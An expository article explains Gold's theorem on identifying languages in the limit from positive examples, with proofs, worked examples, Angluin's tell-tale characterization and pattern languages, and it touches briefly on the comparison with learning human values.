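# Gold's theorem on learning languages from positive examples, and what it implies for learning human values

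## Learning a language from examples: Gold's model

Gold's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of learning, from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. It concerns a learner who sees only correct sentences of an unknown language. For some collections of candidate languages, no such learner can be sure of finding the right one.

Some cognitive scientists take the theorem to show that nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone. According to LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness*, a typical answer to this "paradox" in classical cognitive science is that much of the architecture of the mind is innate. Other people argue that because children do master grammar, a very complex target can be learnable, and perhaps human values are learnable too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* makes a related comparison with parenting.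 Human parents have always had to raise autonomous beings who share their values, which is close to what AI researchers call the alignment problem.

Gold wanted "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" so that he could study how a machine might acquire that ability, as quoted by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. He was also interested in how children learn. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes his setting as a child who hears a growing stock of mostly correct utterances and infers a grammar from them. The claim that infants learn from correct sentences alone is now disputed, according to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), but the mathematics does not depend on it. In the abstract of his 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language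 Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold asks a general question about any class of possible languages and any method of presenting information about one of them, which is whether the information is enough to determine which language it is.

To make the question exact, we have to define what a language is, what a learner is, what the learner sees and what counts as success.

### Strings, languages and grammars

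An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as the letters a and b. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, such as a, ab or bba. The empty string, which has no symbols, also counts. A finite alphabet yields infinitely many strings, and one can put them all in a single list by writing the shorter ones first.

In this theory, a language is any set of strings. The set {a, ab} is a language with two members, and the set of all strings that consist of an even number of a's is an infinite language. To model English, the alphabet could be the English vocabulary and the language could be the set of grammatical sequences of words. Gold considered the languages he studied "too simple to do anything with", but Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, argues that the definition can cover more than word order. The alphabet may include symbols for speech sounds,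 grammatical structure, meaning and the circumstances in which someone utters the sentence, so one string can carry as much information as one utterance in its setting.

A grammar is a finite description of a language, even one with infinitely many strings. For example, one grammar for the even-length runs of a's starts with a placeholder X, which can either become Xaa or be erased. Replacing X with Xaa twice gives Xaaaa, and erasing X then leaves aaaa. Another grammar, in which X can become aXa or be erased, groups the letters differently but produces the same set of strings, so it describes the same language.

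Gold let his learners use two kinds of computer program as grammars. A tester takes any string and reports whether it belongs to the language. A generator prints the strings of the language one after another, without end if the language is infinite. Anyone with a tester can build a generator by running the tester on every string in turn and printing those it accepts, but some languages have a generator but no tester.

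A class of languages is the set of candidates that includes the target, the language the learner is meant to find. The learner may have built-in knowledge of the class, but it does not know which member is the target. A class can contain infinitely many languages even if each has only finitely many strings, as does the main example below, the class of all finite languages over a and b.

### Texts, informants and learners

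Gold considered two basic sources of information. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order and with any number of repetitions. A text may not range too widely, since every string in it must belong to the target, nor too narrowly, since every string of the target must turn up somewhere; this is the gloss in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*. For the language {a, ab}, one text begins a, a, ab, a, ab and goes on repeating those two strings forever. Without the guarantee that every string appears, as Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, points out, a teacher could hide part of the language for good, and the learner would have no hope. (The empty language has no text at all, because there is nothing to show. The examples below leave it aside.)

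An informant labels every string over the alphabet as in or out of the target language. If the target is {a, ab}, an informant might start with a (in), b (out), aa (out), ab (in). Gold studied three forms of informant, and Johnson reports that any class of languages that can be learned with one form can be learned with the others.

A learner with an informant eventually finds out whether the string b is in the language, but a learner with a text cannot tell, as long as b has not appeared, whether it is outside the language or will appear later.

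A learner is a rule that takes the sequence of strings seen so far and returns a guess about the target. It guesses after every string, and the process never stops. The steps put the data in order but have no fixed duration. In Johnson's illustration, the gap between two sentences a child hears may be less than a second or as long as a nap.

Gold required the rule to be an algorithm, something a computer could carry out. Johnson allows any function from finite sequences to guesses. This wider definition makes impossibility proofs stronger, because a class that no function can learn is also one that no program can learn. The definition covers learners that have poor memories, favour simple grammars, or wait for a thousand examples before changing their guess.

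### What counts as success

Gold called his criterion identification in the limit. If each language has a single name, so that guessing a language and guessing its description come to the same thing, the definition reads as follows. A class is identifiable in the limit from text if

there is a learner f such that, for every language L in the class and every text t₁, t₂, t₃, … for L, there is a step n such that f(t₁, …, tₘ) = L for every m ≥ n.

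The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because one learner must work for every language in the class. If each language could have its own learner, every class would be learnable, because for any language there is a learner that ignores the data and always names that language. Lange and colleagues conclude that learning a single language is trivial in this model and that only classes are worth studying. How hard it is to identify English depends on which other languages the learner must distinguish it from.

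The definition requires the learner to succeed on every text. The teacher may show one string a million times before moving on, or hold back the shortest and most common sentence until very late. A learner that succeeds on every natural order but fails on one contrived order has not identified the language.

Because the step n comes last in the definition, it may depend on both the language and the text, so the learner has no fixed deadline. Johnson shows how a deadline would change the problem, using a class of only two languages, {a, b} and {a, c}. Suppose the learner must have the right answer by step 1,000. The teacher shows a, which belongs to both languages, a thousand times. If the learner then guesses {a, b}, the teacher goes on to c; if it guesses {a, c}, the teacher goes on to b. The learner misses the deadline either way, and a later deadline would not help. Without a deadline,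 the learner can guess {a, b} until c appears, then switch to {a, c} for good.

The learner may make any finite number of mistakes, but after step n its guess must not change. Gold's abstract requires that from some time on the guesses "will all be the same and they will be correct", and if the guesses are grammars, this means the same grammar each time. A learner that alternated forever between the two grammars for even runs of a's would therefore fail, even though it described the right set of strings at every step.

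The learner also does not have to know that it has succeeded. Shafer illustrates this with a game about sets of whole numbers, which can stand in for strings. The teacher has a set in mind and reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18 the learner guesses the multiples of six, and it keeps that guess after 60. After 14 it switches to the even numbers, and it keeps that guess after 1002. The teacher never comments on any guess. If the target is the set of even numbers, the learner was right from the fourth example on, but only the teacher knows that. Shafer compares the learner to a scientist, whose hypothesis can be contradicted by observations but never finally confirmed.

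### A learner for the finite languages

A simple learner can identify the class of all finite languages in the limit from text by guessing, at each step, exactly the set of strings seen so far. Suppose the target is {a, ab, bba} and the text begins with the six strings in this table.

| Step | String shown | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | {ab} |
| 2 | a | {a, ab} |
| 3 | ab | {a, ab} |
| 4 | a | {a, ab} |
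| 5 | bba | {a, ab, bba} |
| 6 | ab | {a, ab, bba} |

The guess stops changing at step 5. Every later string is a repetition of one of the three, so the guess stays correct forever.

The same argument works for any finite target. A text includes every string of the target, so each string first appears at some step. Because the target has finitely many strings, the last of these first appearances comes at some step N. From then on, the learner has seen every string of the target and nothing else, so its guess is the target. The teacher can make N as large as they like. If bba had first appeared at step 5,000,000, the learner would have been wrong until that step.

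The table also shows why the learner cannot tell when it has finished. Its wrong guess stayed the same from step 2 to step 4, just as its correct guess does from step 5 on. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases from the data, because the first six strings could also begin a text for {a, ab, bba, bb}. Gold also defined a stricter criterion, under which the learner must announce after finitely many steps that its answer is correct. No learner can meet this criterion for all finite languages, because after the announcement the teacher can present a new string, and everything shown before it also fits the larger language.

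The same rule never guesses an infinite language correctly, because it always guesses a finite set. To learn an infinite language, a learner must at some point guess a set that includes more than it has seen.

### The ladder of language classes

Gold measured his learners against a standard series of language classes, each containing all the languages of the class before it and some new ones. Johnson gives the rule forms for the grammars in the series. Capital letters in the rules are placeholders like the X above, and small letters are symbols of the alphabet.

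- Finite languages have finitely many strings, so a plain list describes each of them.
- Regular languages need only rules that turn a placeholder into one letter (A → b) or into a letter followed by a placeholder (A → aB). The repetitions ab, abab, ababab and so on form one.
- Context-free languages allow a placeholder to turn into any sequence of letters and placeholders, whatever stands next to it. They include the language of some number of a's followed by equally many b's.
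- Context-sensitive languages allow the replacement to depend on the neighbouring symbols, which makes it possible to match three runs, as in equal numbers of a's, b's and c's.
- Primitive recursive languages have a tester that uses only loops whose length the program fixes before it enters them.
- Recursive languages have some tester that always reaches an answer, though there may be no such advance limit on its loops.
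- Recursively enumerable languages have a generator and may have no tester. Someone who waits for a particular string to come out of the generator may wait forever without learning that it never will.

Not all natural languages are regular. Linguists have sometimes thought they were context-free, but Johnson credits Higginbotham (1984) with disproving this for English.

A learner that identifies a class of languages also identifies every smaller class inside it, because it has fewer languages to tell apart. So if no learner can identify a class, none can identify a larger class that contains it. Gold could therefore look for the level of the hierarchy at which learning fails. According to Johnson, learners with an informant can identify classes up to the primitive recursive languages. Learners given text in an arbitrary order can identify the class of finite languages, but Gold proved that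 they cannot identify even the class of regular languages.

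## The theorem and its proof

The class of all finite languages is learnable from text, but adding a single infinite language makes it unlearnable. A class is superfinite if it contains every finite language over the alphabet and at least one infinite language. In *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, Scholz (2004) states Gold's theorem as the claim that no superfinite class is identifiable in the limit from text.

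The infinite language can be very simple, such as all runs of a's (a, aa, aaa and so on). A learner that always guesses this language learns it at once, and a learner that guesses exactly the strings seen so far learns every finite language. The theorem shows that no single learner can do both.

### A more general form

Johnson proves a broader statement, from which Gold's theorem follows. Suppose a class contains an infinite ascending chain of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each properly contained in the next, and also contains their union L∞. Johnson says that such a class has the Gold Property, and he proves that no learner can identify it. This holds whatever other languages the class contains, because a learner for the whole class would also have to learn the chain and its union.

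Every superfinite class has the Gold Property. To see this, take an infinite language L in the class and list its strings without repetition as s₁, s₂, s₃, …. Let Lₙ be the set of the first n strings on the list. Each Lₙ is finite, so it belongs to the class. Each Lₙ₊₁ contains Lₙ and one more string. Every string of L is on the list, so the union of the chain is L. For the infinite language {ab, abab, ababab, …}, the chain begins {ab}, {ab, abab}, {ab, abab, ababab}.

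Johnson's form of the theorem also covers classes that contain no finite languages. For example, let K₁ contain every string of b's and the string a, let K₂ contain every string of b's and the strings a and aa, and so on. These languages and their union are all infinite, so the class they make up is not superfinite, but no learner can identify it.

### The proof on runs of a's

Let L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and let L∞ be the set of all runs of a's. Take any learner at all. A teacher can build a sequence of strings in stages that defeats it:

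1. In stage 1 the teacher shows a, again and again, until the learner guesses L₁.
2. In stage 2 the teacher shows aa, and then alternates between a and aa until the learner guesses L₂.
3. In stage n the teacher shows the run of n a's, and then cycles through all the strings of Lₙ until the learner guesses Lₙ. Stage n + 1 follows.

If some stage never ends, say stage 5, the teacher cycles through the strings of L₅ forever. Every string from the earlier stages also belongs to L₅, because L₅ contains L₁ to L₄. The whole sequence is therefore a text for L₅. The learner never guesses L₅ during stage 5, so it fails to identify L₅.

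Suppose instead that every stage ends. The sequence contains only runs of a's, and each run appears at the start of its own stage, so the sequence is a text for L∞. The learner guesses L₁ at the end of stage 1, L₂ at the end of stage 2, and so on. Its guess changes infinitely often, so it fails to identify L∞.

Either some stage never ends or every stage ends, so the learner fails on at least one language in the class. The proof works for any learner, so every learner fails. The same stages work for any chain together with its union. If the languages in the chain are infinite, the teacher must also go through a list of all the strings in the union and show each one as soon as the chain reaches a language that contains it, so that none is left out.

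Because the languages form an ascending chain, strings shown at one stage of the proof are still legitimate at every later stage. Because the class also contains their union, L∞, an endless series of completed stages is a text for some language in the class. Without L∞, the learner would still change its guess forever on the endless series, but the series would not be a text for any language in the class, so the proof would not show a failure to learn. This is why the finite languages are learnable by themselves.

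Johnson points out that the teacher who looks at the learner's guesses is only a convenient way to describe the sequence. A learner is a fixed rule, so its guess after any given strings is already determined. The theorem requires only that each learner have some bad text, which can differ between learners.

The proof also does not depend on how the learner works. Johnson criticises several cognitive scientists for reading the theorem as a result about one unrealistic learner. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff described "Gold's learner" as unbiased, and Fiona Cowie argued that children are not "Gold-style learners" because they do not test every possible grammar. But the theorem also covers learners with biases or poor memories. Johnson suspects that the confusion comes from identification by enumeration, a method Gold used elsewhere in his paper to prove that some classes are learnable.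 In this method, the learner has a list of all the candidates and always guesses the first one that fits the data.

Identification by enumeration fails on a superfinite class. Suppose L∞ is the hundredth language on the list. Then infinitely many of the languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … come after it. If the target is one of these, every string in the text is also in L∞, so the learner never gets past the hundredth language. Moving L∞ further down the list does not help, because only finitely many languages can come before it.

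### Bold Bonnie and Cautious Connie

Scholz illustrates the dilemma with two imaginary learners that she and Geoffrey Pullum introduced in 2003. Bold Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language. If the target is a finite subset of that language, no string in the text can refute her guess. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language as long as some finite language fits the data. In a superfinite class one always does, because the set of strings seen so far is itself a finite language in the class. So if the target is infinite, Connie guesses larger and larger finite languages forever.

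Scholz was replying to the psychologist Brian MacWhinney, who had proposed that children avoid the problem by learning conservatively. Connie learns as conservatively as possible, and she fails. According to Scholz, Gold showed that every strategy has either Bonnie's problem or Connie's.

Many strategies lie between the two. Johnson mentions one that seems sensible, in which the learner switches to a smaller language after 1,000 sentences in a row that all belong to the smaller one. To follow this strategy through the proof, we can shorten the wait to three strings. The learner guesses L∞ unless the last three strings all repeated earlier ones, in which case it guesses the set of strings seen so far.

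| Stage | Strings the teacher shows | The learner's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a, a, a | L∞, L∞, L∞, L₁ |
| 2 | aa, a, aa, a | L∞, L∞, L∞, L₂ |
| 3 | aaa, a, aa, aaa | L∞, L∞, L∞, L₃ |
| 4 | aaaa, a, aa, aaa | L∞, L∞, L∞, L₄ |

Every stage ends after four strings, so the sequence is a text for L∞, and the learner switches back and forth on it forever. Waiting for 1,000 repetitions would only make the stages longer, because the teacher would supply 1,000 repetitions. Even if the learner doubled its wait after each switch, the teacher would only have to keep repeating a string until the next switch.

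This patient learner is much better than Bonnie or Connie. It identifies every finite language on every text, because it settles on the right answer after three repetitions once the last new string has appeared. It also gets L∞ right on many texts, including the natural one that lists a, aa, aaa and so on in order of length. It fails only on texts for L∞ that keep having runs of three repetitions, but Gold's definition requires success on every text.

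Scholz writes that Bonnie "can never recover" from guessing too large a language. That is true of a learner that gives up a guess only when a string contradicts it. The patient learner drops L∞ without a contradiction, which lets it recover when the target is finite, but it also drops L∞ when L∞ is correct. So to divide all learners between Bonnie and Connie, we have to define the two problems by their results, Bonnie's as failing on some finite language and Connie's as failing on the infinite one.

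### Why learning the infinite language costs infinitely many finite ones

Shafer gives another proof, which shows more exactly what goes wrong for a learner that identifies the infinite language. It uses locking sequences. A locking sequence for a language L is a finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner's guess never changes, whatever further strings from L it sees and in whatever order.

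Any learner that identifies L has a locking sequence for L, and the guess on which it locks is L. To prove this, suppose there were no locking sequence. Then after any finite sequence of strings from L, some further strings from L would make the learner change its guess. The teacher could take an ordinary text for L and, after each string, insert the strings that cause a change. The result would still be a text for L, because it contains all the strings of L and no others, but the learner's guess would change infinitely often, so the learner would not identify L. The learner cannot lock on a wrong guess, because a text for L could begin with that locking sequence and the learner would then be wrong forever.

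Gold's theorem follows. Suppose a learner identifies L∞ and its locking sequence is a, aa, aaa. The teacher shows these three strings and then repeats a forever. This is a text for L₃, but every string in it also belongs to L∞, so the learner keeps guessing L∞ and fails to identify L₃.

The learner fails on many other languages for the same reason. After the locking sequence, the teacher could show the strings of any finite language that contains a, aa and aaa and consists of runs of a's, such as L₄, L₅, L₆ or {a, aa, aaa, aaaaaaa}, and the learner's guess would stay at L∞. A learner that identifies L∞ therefore fails on infinitely many finite languages. Conversely, a learner that identifies every finite language fails on every infinite language, meaning that each infinite language has at least one text on which the learner does not settle on the right answer.

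### Gold's Theorem I.8

Gold's own version is Theorem I.8 of his 1967 paper, and Johnson quotes the theorem in an appendix. Gold assumes that the text is recursive, meaning that a computer program could print it, and that the learner guesses generators, not testers. He proves that, under these conditions, no class containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language is identifiable in the limit.

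This differs from Johnson's general form in three ways.

- Gold's learners have to be computable and Johnson's need not be, so Johnson's theorem rules out more learners.
- Gold's teacher can use only texts that a program could print, whereas Johnson's can use any text. In this respect Gold's theorem is the stronger one, because his learners fail even against a more limited teacher.
- Gold's theorem is about superfinite classes, and Johnson's is about any class that contains an ascending chain with its union.

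We cannot combine the stronger half of each theorem. The theorem would be false if the learner could be any function but the teacher could show only texts that a program prints. We can put all such texts in one infinite list. An uncomputable learner could work down the list, always guessing the language of the first text that agrees with the strings so far. It would discard each wrong text once it differed from the real one, and would eventually settle on the right language.

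Gold proved Theorem I.8 for recursive text and generators, but the result extends easily to arbitrary text and testers. A learner that has to cope with every text has to cope with the recursive ones, so a class that is unlearnable from recursive text is also unlearnable from arbitrary text. Anyone with a tester can build a generator from it, so a learner that could succeed by guessing testers could also succeed by guessing generators, which the theorem rules out.

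A proof of the theorem must show that a program can print the text that defeats the learner, and the staged proof on runs of a's does not quite show this. In that proof the teacher must recognise when the learner has guessed Lₙ, but if the guess is a generator, no program can tell in general whether it prints exactly the strings of Lₙ. Johnson says Gold's proof is somewhat more complicated than his own and draws on earlier theorems in the paper. One can also adapt the idea of a locking sequence, so that the teacher only has to notice when a guess changes.

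Suppose the learner and the teacher are both programs, and the teacher has its own copy of the learner. The teacher tries continuations of the sequence so far, all made of runs of a's, until one makes the learner change its guess. It adds this continuation, then the shortest run of a's that has not yet appeared, and searches again. If every search succeeds, the teacher prints a text for L∞ on which the learner's guess never stops changing.

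If some search never succeeds, the learner will keep its current guess whatever runs of a's come next. If m is at least the length of the longest string shown so far, the teacher could continue with a text for Lₘ or Lₘ₊₁, and the learner would make the same guess in both cases. That guess is wrong for at least one of the two languages. A simple program can print either text, since it only has to print the strings shown so far and then repeat a finite list.

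### Gold's results for text and informant

Gold studied learners under several combinations of conditions. Besides arbitrary and recursive text, he considered primitive recursive text, which a program can print using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. The table gives his results as Johnson reports them.

| What the learner sees | What it guesses | Learnable | Not learnable |
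|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of informant | Tester or generator | Primitive recursive languages | Recursive languages |
| Arbitrary text | Tester or generator | Finite languages | Any superfinite class |
| Recursive text | Tester or generator | Finite languages | Any superfinite class |
| Primitive recursive text | Tester | Finite languages | Any superfinite class |
| Primitive recursive text | Generator | Recursively enumerable languages | None of Gold's classes |

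The exception in the last row depends on limiting the order in which the teacher can present the strings, and it disappears if the learner has to guess testers. Gold's Theorem I.9 covers that case. According to Johnson, the difficult part of its proof is producing a primitive recursive text that fools the given learner.

According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages are learnable from an informant. The table extends this to the primitive recursive languages.

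The limits for informants and for texts have different causes. With an informant, a learner that need not be computable could identify even the recursive languages by listing them all and using identification by enumeration. If a language on the list is wrong, the informant eventually gives some string a label that contradicts it, so the learner always reaches the right language. Computable learners fail because no program can produce a suitable list. With an arbitrary text, the strings do not contain enough information, so even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot identify a superfinite class, as Johnson's version of the proof shows.

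### Regular and context-free languages

The theorem applies to the more complex classes in Gold's hierarchy, starting with the regular languages. The rules X → a and X → aX form a regular grammar that produces every run of a's, so L∞ is regular. The rules X → a, X → aY, Y → a, Y → aZ and Z → a produce exactly a, aa and aaa, so L₃ is regular, and the same method works for every other Lₙ. The class of regular languages therefore contains an ascending chain and its union, so no learner can identify it from text.

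Every larger class in the hierarchy, from the context-free languages up to the recursively enumerable ones, contains the regular languages, so no learner can identify any of these classes from text either. The finite languages are the only class in the hierarchy that a learner can identify from arbitrary text.

This result is easy to get wrong. MacWhinney wrote that "finite-state grammars can be acquired from positive evidence" ("finite-state" is another name for regular). Scholz replies that Gold's theorem implies the opposite, because the finite-state languages include every finite language and some infinite ones. She assumes MacWhinney meant finite languages.

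### Superfinite classes and infinite languages

"Superfinite" describes a class of languages, so it makes no sense to ask whether English is superfinite. Nor does the theorem imply that some particular language is too hard to learn, since a single language is always trivial to learn in Gold's model. Johnson criticises Jeffrey Elman and colleagues for writing in 1996 that sentences with relative clauses have features that may, according to Gold, make "a language unlearnable".

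The theorem is also compatible with learning infinite languages, and many classes of them are easy to learn. The finite languages are the only learnable class in most of the table's text rows because Gold's larger classes all contain every finite language as well as some infinite ones, and this combination makes them unlearnable from text. Johnson notes that an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a string. For instance, one language could consist of all strings with one a followed by some number of b's, the next of all strings with two a's followed by some number of b's, and so on. Each language is infinite, and a single example identifies it.

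Shafer gives an example in which the languages overlap almost completely. Each candidate language is the set of all positive whole numbers except one. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. Suppose the target is every number except 4, and the text begins 2, 1, 5, 3. The learner first guesses that 1 is missing, then 3, then 3 again, and then 4. It never changes its guess after that, because 4 never appears. The same method works for any target in the class, since all the numbers smaller than the missing one eventually appear.

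A learnable class can also contain L∞ together with some of its finite subsets. One example is the class containing only L₁ to L₁₀₀ and L∞. The learner guesses Lₙ while the longest run of a's so far has length n ≤ 100, and L∞ once it has seen a longer run. This works because every text for L∞ eventually includes a run of more than 100 a's. If the class contains every Lₙ as well as L∞, there is no length at which the learner can safely switch to L∞, so the class is unlearnable.

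An ascending chain together with its union makes a class unlearnable, but a class can be unlearnable without one. Shafer asks his students to consider the sets that contain every positive whole number except one, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. None of the sets with a missing number lies inside another, so the class contains no infinite ascending chain, but it is still unlearnable. A learner that identifies the full set has a locking sequence for it. This sequence is finite, so it omits some number, say 50. After presenting the sequence, the teacher can go on to show every number except 50, and the learner will keep guessing that no number is missing. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition that separates learnable from unlearnable classes, and it covers both this example and Gold's.

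## Which classes of languages can be learned from positive examples

Angluin's condition deals with Bold Bonnie's problem, that no string in the text can refute a guess that is too large. The learner needs some other reason to reject such a guess, and Angluin found it in what she called tell-tales:

A tell-tale for a language L in a class is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

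Angluin proved that a class of languages is identifiable in the limit from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) state this version of the theorem in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. The learner can be any function, and the class need only be countable, meaning that its languages can be put in a single list. Any class of languages that have grammars is countable, because grammars are finite.

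A tell-tale rules out only the rival languages that lie strictly inside the target. In the class of sets that contain every positive whole number except one, {1} is a tell-tale for the set without 4, because no other set in the class lies inside that set. But {1} is also a tell-tale for the set without 5, so a learner who has seen only 1 does not yet know the target. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) informally describes a tell-tale as a fingerprint that distinguishes a language from any other that contains the same strings, which is too strong if taken literally.

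### Why tell-tales are sufficient

Suppose every language in the class has a tell-tale, and the learner has a list of the candidates, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, with a tell-tale for each. At every step the learner guesses the first candidate on the list that passes two tests:

- The candidate contains every string seen so far.
- Every string of the candidate's tell-tale has already appeared.

If no candidate passes both, the learner guesses C₁.

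Say the target first occurs on the list as C₄₀. Its tell-tale is finite, so after some step all of the tell-tale's strings have appeared, and C₄₀ passes both tests from then on. The learner must also stop guessing the 39 earlier candidates. If one of them lacks some string of the target, that string eventually appears and the candidate fails the first test from then on. If it contains the whole target, then the target is a proper subset of it and, by definition, cannot contain its tell-tale. Some string of that tell-tale therefore never appears, and the candidate never passes the second test. After finitely many steps, the learner guesses C₄₀ and never changes its guess.

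Identification by enumeration uses only the first test, which can never eliminate a candidate that is too large.

### Why tell-tales are necessary

The converse follows from locking sequences. A learner that identifies a language L has a finite locking sequence for it, after which it keeps guessing L as long as it sees only strings from L. Let T be the set of strings in this sequence. If some language L′ in the class contained T and lay properly inside L, the teacher could show the locking sequence and continue with a text for L′. The learner would keep guessing L and fail to identify L′. So if the learner identifies the whole class, no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

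The class that contains L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞, the set of all runs of a's, can't be learned from positive examples because L∞ has no tell-tale. Any finite set T of runs of a's has a longest run, of length n say, so T lies inside Lₙ, which lies properly inside L∞. T is therefore not a tell-tale for L∞. Every other language in the class has a tell-tale. For example, {aaa} is a tell-tale for L₃ because neither L₁ nor L₂ contains aaa.

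The condition also explains why Shafer's class can't be learned. The class contains the full set of positive whole numbers and every set made by removing one number from it. The full set has no tell-tale because any finite set T omits some number, and the set that lacks only that number contains T and is a proper subset of the full set.

### What a computable learner needs

The learner in the sufficiency proof needs a tell-tale for every candidate, and a computer program may have no way to find them. Angluin therefore gave a stricter condition for computable learners. It applies to classes for which one program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given candidate on the list. A program can identify such a class if and only if the tell-tales are uniformly enumerable, meaning that a single procedure, given any candidate's position on the list, prints the strings of a tell-tale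 for that candidate.

Lange and colleagues point out that the procedure does not have to signal when it has printed the last string. The learner runs it a little longer at each step and treats the strings printed so far as the tell-tale. It may guess too large a language while the tell-tale is incomplete, but every tell-tale is finite, so this mistake cannot last forever.

If tell-tales exist but no procedure prints them, a program can still succeed in a weaker sense. Lange and colleagues report that it can eventually make only guesses that describe the right language, although it may keep switching between different descriptions. This does not meet Gold's criterion.

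If the procedure does stop after the last string, the learner can be conservative, changing its guess only when a string contradicts that guess. Steffen Lange and Thomas Zeugmann showed that requiring learners to be conservative makes some learnable classes unlearnable for computer programs. Their example class contains an infinite language for each computer program k, consisting of k a's followed by any number of b's. If program k stops after s steps, the class also contains the language of k a's followed by at most m b's, for each m from 1 to s.

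A learner can guess the infinite language while it runs program k in the background. If program k stops, the learner knows all the finite candidates and switches to the smallest one that fits the data, or stays with the infinite language if none fits. A conservative learner can't make this switch, because the infinite language also fits. It would have to wait until no finite candidate was possible before it guessed the infinite language. If it made that guess after seeing at most m b's, program k would either stop within m steps or never stop, and running it for m steps would show which. But no program can decide for every k whether program k stops, so no computable learner can be conservative and identify the class.

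### The multiples of a number

Many infinite classes of infinite languages have tell-tales. One example is the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, with numbers again standing in for strings. The learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

| Number shown | Candidates that still fit | Guess |
|---|---|---|
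| 12 | Multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | Multiples of 12 |
| 18 | Multiples of 1, 2, 3, 6 | Multiples of 6 |
| 10 | Multiples of 1, 2 | Multiples of 2 |

If the target is the multiples of i, every number in the text is divisible by i, so the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far never falls below i. The number i must eventually appear, and from then on the greatest common divisor is exactly i.

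If the first number is 12, the learner can change its guess at most three times, because each change divides the current number by at least one prime factor and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has only three. The teacher can force many changes by starting with a number that has many prime factors. If the first number is 1,048,576 = 2²⁰, the learner may change its guess twenty times.

The tell-tale for the multiples of i is {i}. For instance, the only candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 6. Each of these contains every multiple of 6, so none is a proper subset of the multiples of 6.

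The multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on form an infinite chain of languages in this class, each contained in the one before. The proof of Gold's theorem needs an infinite chain in which each language is contained in the next. This class has no such chain, because a number has only finitely many divisors.

Adding all the finite sets of positive whole numbers to the class makes it superfinite, so no learner can identify it. The multiples of 6 have the same texts as before, but {6} is no longer a tell-tale for them, because {6} is now a candidate itself. No larger finite set works either, because every finite set of multiples of 6 is also a candidate. If the target is {6, 12, 18} and the text lists 6, 12, 18 and then repeats these numbers, the old learner keeps guessing the multiples of 6.

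Adding far fewer sets would have been enough to make the whole class unlearnable. If we add only {6}, {6, 12}, {6, 12, 18} and so on, the multiples of 6 no longer have a tell-tale, though every other language in the class still does.

The union of two learnable classes can be unlearnable. The finite sets are learnable by themselves, and so are the sets of multiples, but the two classes together are not. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* contrasts this with the standard statistical theory of classification, in which the union of two learnable classes is always learnable.

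### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Finding a tell-tale for every language in a class can be hard, so Angluin also gave a simpler test. A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. The sets of multiples have finite thickness, and the number 12, for example, belongs to only six of them. Angluin proved that every class with finite thickness is learnable if a single program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given language in the class.

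If each string belongs to only finitely many languages in a class, then every language L in the class has a tell-tale. We can build one by starting with any string s in L and adding, for each language in the class that contains s and lies properly inside L, one string of L that it lacks. Only finitely many languages in the class contain s, so the tell-tale is finite. The same reasoning shows that every class with finitely many languages is learnable, a fact that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) credits to Gold.

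For a class with finite thickness, a learner can guess the intersection of the remaining candidates, which are the languages in the class that contain every string seen so far. After the first string, only finitely many candidates remain. Each candidate that lacks some string of the target is eventually ruled out, until every remaining candidate contains the whole target. The target is one of them, so their intersection is the target. When the languages are the sets of multiples of each number, this is the greatest-common-divisor learner. For example, if the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen is 6, the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 6, and their intersection is the multiples of 6.

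A class can be learnable without finite thickness. For example, the class of all finite languages is learnable, even though the string a belongs to infinitely many of them.

Angluin's best-known example of a rich class with finite thickness is the pattern languages. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as axbx. Its language consists of all the strings made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. Over the letters a and b, replacing x with a gives aaba, and replacing x with ab gives aabbab. The pattern xx produces every string made of a shorter string written twice, a language that no context-free grammar can describe.

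The pattern languages have finite thickness because a replacement cannot be empty. A string is therefore at least as long as any pattern that produces it, and there are only finitely many patterns up to a given length if we ignore the names of the variables. Over a and b, the only patterns that produce the string aa are aa, ax, xa, xx, xy and x. The strings aa and ab form a tell-tale for the pattern ax. The only other patterns that produce both of them are xy and x, whose languages are larger.

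Learnability depends on the rule that variables cannot be empty. If they can be, the patterns xx, xxyy, xxyyzz and so on all produce aa, so the class no longer has finite thickness. According to Lange and colleagues, the learnability of this wider class was an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is unlearnable for alphabets of several sizes.

Angluin studied another pair of classes that differ only slightly. Both consist of regular languages whose descriptions use only letters placed side by side and a repetition mark, written +. If + means "one or more times", (a)+(b)+ describes one or more a's followed by one or more b's. The class of all languages with such descriptions has finite thickness and is learnable. If + means "zero or more times", the class is unlearnable over any alphabet with at least two letters.

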